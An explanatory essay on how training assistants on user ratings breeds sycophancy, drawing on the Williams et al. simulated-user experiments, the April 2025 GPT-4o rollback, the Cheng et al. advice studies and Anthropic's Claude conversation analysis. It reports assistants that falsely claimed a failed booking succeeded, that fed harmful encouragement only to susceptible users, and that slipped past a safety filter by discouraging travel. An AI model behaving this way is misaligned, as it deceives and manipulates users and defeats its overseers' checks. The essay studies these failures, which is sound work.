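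Suppose the tenant has moved out and asks an assistant whether she was right to send her landlord an angry email about the deposit. Suppose also that of 100 people who ask about a quarrel like this, 60 were in the right and 40 in the wrong. They give a thumbs-up 80% of the time when told they were right and 50% of the time when told they were wrong. An honest assistant then gets 60 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.5 = 68 thumbs-ups. An assistant that tells everyone they were right gets 80, but it misleads 40 people.

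Training on these ratings would favour the flattering assistant, even if nobody at the company wanted it to. Half of the people in the wrong approved of the honest answer, but a difference in the average rating is enough to produce this effect. The result might change if people gave their ratings a month later, once the landlord had replied.

### Simulated users who are easy to sway

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that training on ratings can lead to worse behaviour than flattery. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate the conversations. They trained the assistant on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process. Harmful behaviour appeared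 within a few rounds.

In one task, the assistant had to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, it sometimes claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to discourage the user from taking the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In other tasks, it agreed with extreme political opinions and encouraged harmful plans that users wanted it to support.

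The researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible in one set of therapy-like conversations. These users approved of harmful encouragement, while the others preferred sensible advice. The assistant could see some background on each user, and it learned to give harmful encouragement to the susceptible users and sensible advice to the rest. This also happened when the background didn't describe anyone as gullible.

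A second invented example shows why ratings can produce this split. Suppose 70% of ordinary users and 30% of susceptible users approve of sensible advice, while 10% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible users approve of harmful encouragement. If 2% of users are susceptible, giving everyone sensible advice earns an approval rate of 69.2%. Giving harmful encouragement to the susceptible users, and sensible advice to everyone else, raises it to 70.4%. A company that looked only at the average would see approval rise by about one point.

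Standard tests did not reveal the problem either. After training with 2% susceptible users, the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not change. Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect on its behaviour, even when they made up to 75% of the data. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, however, filtering stopped the assistant from lying about the booking but led it to discourage people from travelling, which is harder to detect.

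Hiding a failed booking by discouraging the trip fits the definition of manipulation, because the user doesn't know the reason for the advice. But it doesn't follow that the model planned to deceive. When Williams and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning in the therapy-like task, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at an answer, though.

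The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often that happens in real products. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some users reward harmful advice, and they acknowledge that one of the tasks was unrealistic. The model also trained mainly on user ratings, whereas companies combine ratings with many other signals. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than leading assistants are thought to have. No real people took part, partly for ethical reasons. But the researchers cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real people about factual and coding questions.

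### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see a problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

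The update combined several changes, including the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training. OpenAI initially concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought user ratings had probably made the shift larger, and noted that an assistant's memory of past conversations can sometimes make sycophancy worse. This supports the mechanism, but OpenAI does not describe any test that separated the effects of the changes, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

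Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. But the company's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and its other tests looked good. The small group of users who tried the update also seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it based on their reaction, a decision it later called wrong. User approval had helped train the model and then helped justify its release, so the user trial was poorly suited to catching a model that had become too good at winning approval.

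OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user ratings were good. It had earlier promised, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### How flattering advice affects people

A model can be sycophantic without anyone noticing a sudden change like the one in April 2025. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how often 11 models endorsed what users said they had done. When users asked for general advice, human advisers endorsed their actions 39% of the time, and the models' average was reported as 47% higher. This appears to mean 47 percentage points, or a rate of about 86%, because the preprint's chart shows it as a difference from the human rate. A relative increase of 47% would give only about 57%. News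 reports on the published version repeat its similar figure of "49% more often" without making this distinction.

The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong and other members vote. They chose only posts whose writers had lost the vote, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. One person had hung bags of rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins, and GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable", according to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026). The human rate on these posts was 0% because the researchers selected them by the majority's verdict. Some Reddit members presumably disagreed with the majority, so individual human advisers would sometimes have sided with the writer too.

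A third test used 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) reports that chatbots endorsed such behaviour 47% of the time, but this percentage counts only answers that clearly endorsed or clearly criticised the action. The typical model took a clear side in only about 1,430 cases, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of all the actions. Some of the other answers may have encouraged the user more subtly, for instance by offering practical help without questioning the plan.

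Cheng and colleagues then ran two preregistered experiments on the effects of such answers. In one, 804 people read about an imagined conflict and an AI's response to it. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned people to a sycophantic AI or one that did not simply take their side. The table shows the difference that sycophancy made, measured on seven-point scales.

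| | Imagined conflict | Own past conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 2.04 points higher | 1.04 points higher |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | 1.45 points lower | 0.49 points lower |

In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. This supports the assumption in the angry email example that agreement gets better ratings on average.

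Both experiments compared a sycophantic AI with a more critical one, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. They also measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. In the second experiment, nobody heard the other side of the conflict, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. But sycophantic advice might still mislead people who were at fault, since an exploratory analysis found that it mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

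The *Science* paper by Cheng and colleagues (2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, the advice had the same effects when it was given in a neutral tone or when people were told it came from an AI. Tone did matter in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, where people accepted more of a chatbot's wrong answers when it was warm. Dan Jurafsky, who worked with Cheng on the study, said in a news release quoted by HealthDay that users know that models flatter them but don't know how the flattery affects them. If so, users would learn little from a warning that chatbots flatter people.

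The models tested included GPT-4o and GPT-5, so the rates may not apply to newer assistants. Anthropic says sycophancy has declined across model generations but has not disappeared, though its summary of the Claude study described below gives no figures for the decline. ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both responded to the *Science* paper by pointing to their recent work on the problem.

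### Distortion in real conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues, a team that included researchers from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, analysed about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 to see how often something similar happens in ordinary use. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. One version of Claude filtered out conversations where the problem was unlikely to come up, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest for three kinds of "disempowerment potential".

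| Kind | What the classifier looked for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms or creates false beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user leaves personal decisions or actions to Claude | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

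A mild case might be a user asking whether to send a message now. In severe cases of reality distortion, Claude emphatically confirmed users' beliefs that they were the target of a conspiracy or were divine. Such agreement was the most common way Claude might have distorted people's beliefs, while outright invention was rare. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion. The rate was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations.

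The word "potential" matters because the ratings for values and actions mostly measure how much people delegate, not whether the result conflicts with what they care about. If the tenant asks Claude to write a difficult message to her sister and sends it unchanged, she has delegated an action that involves her values, but the message may still say exactly what she wanted to say.

The severe rates also depend on how well the classifier separates severe cases from moderate ones. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but a moderate case rated as severe would still count as within one level. Moderate reality distortion is about five times as common as severe, so if the classifier rated one moderate case in ten as severe, these errors could account for about half of the severe cases. Severe cases would be undercounted if the classifier rated them too low or the initial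 filter excluded them. The filter missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings.

The researchers looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who returned to the conversation and said they regretted sending a message Claude had written. They found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations and of distorted beliefs in 0.048%. The true rates could be higher, because the researchers couldn't see what people did after closing the chat, and someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never tell Claude. They could also be lower, because the classifier may have mistaken some users' remarks for evidence of harm.

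Sharma and colleagues studied changes over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common, especially from about June 2025. Two new Claude models had been released shortly before, but the increase was gradual, so they can't fully explain it. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Or, as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, users may have sent fewer ratings about them, making personal conversations a larger share of the sample. The data therefore don't show that Claude became more likely to distort people's judgement.

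Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply. But the pattern fits the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, and suggests that training directly on users' ratings could make the problem worse.

Preference models do not necessarily pass this bias on. Sharma and colleagues used Claude to help write 360 test conversations designed to elicit replies that took over the user's judgement. They generated 32 replies to each and used one of Anthropic's preference models to choose the best. This barely changed the share of replies that took over the user's judgement. The preference model had learned to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may have partly offset the appeal of agreement, though not enough to discourage such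 replies.

### Low rates and willing users

Although a rate of 1 in 1,300 is low, Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. This figure gives only a sense of scale, because it assumes that Claude's rate applies to a chatbot with different users and training.

It also doesn't show how many people are affected. If the risk were the same in every conversation, about 18% of people who have five conversations a week (260 a year) would have at least one severe case in a year. If a few people have such conversations repeatedly, far fewer are affected, but each of them faces a much greater risk. The study examined each conversation separately, so its results don't show which is true. It did find higher rates among people who seemed to be in a crisis or strongly attached to Claude, which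 suggests that the risk is concentrated.

Anthropic stresses that these users "are not being passively manipulated", since they ask what to do and usually accept the reply. This fairly distinguishes their case from that of the simulated booking assistant, which hid its reason for discouraging a trip. The Claude study also offers no evidence that Claude targets susceptible people to win better ratings. Asking for direction can be sensible, as when people consult doctors and friends. An assistant that answered every personal question by asking about the user's values would soon become tiresome.

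But someone who asks "am I wrong?" may want an honest judgement. If the assistant agrees with her because agreement tends to win approval, its answer is still misleading, even though she asked for it. The tenant can reasonably let an assistant word her apology, but she can't decide whether she owes one if the assistant has left out her landlord's side of the story. The harm depends less on how much people delegate than on whether the assistant will disagree with them. The Claude study doesn't separate the two well, because its classifier can count a direct answer to a moral question as a problem even when the answer is honest.

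Companies could try to correct the incentive by asking people to rate advice again after acting on it. In the Claude data, ratings fell below average when users showed signs of regretting an action or a moral judgement, so later ratings might teach a model to avoid some bad advice. Later ratings would help less with false beliefs. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated those conversations above average, presumably because they didn't know the belief was false.
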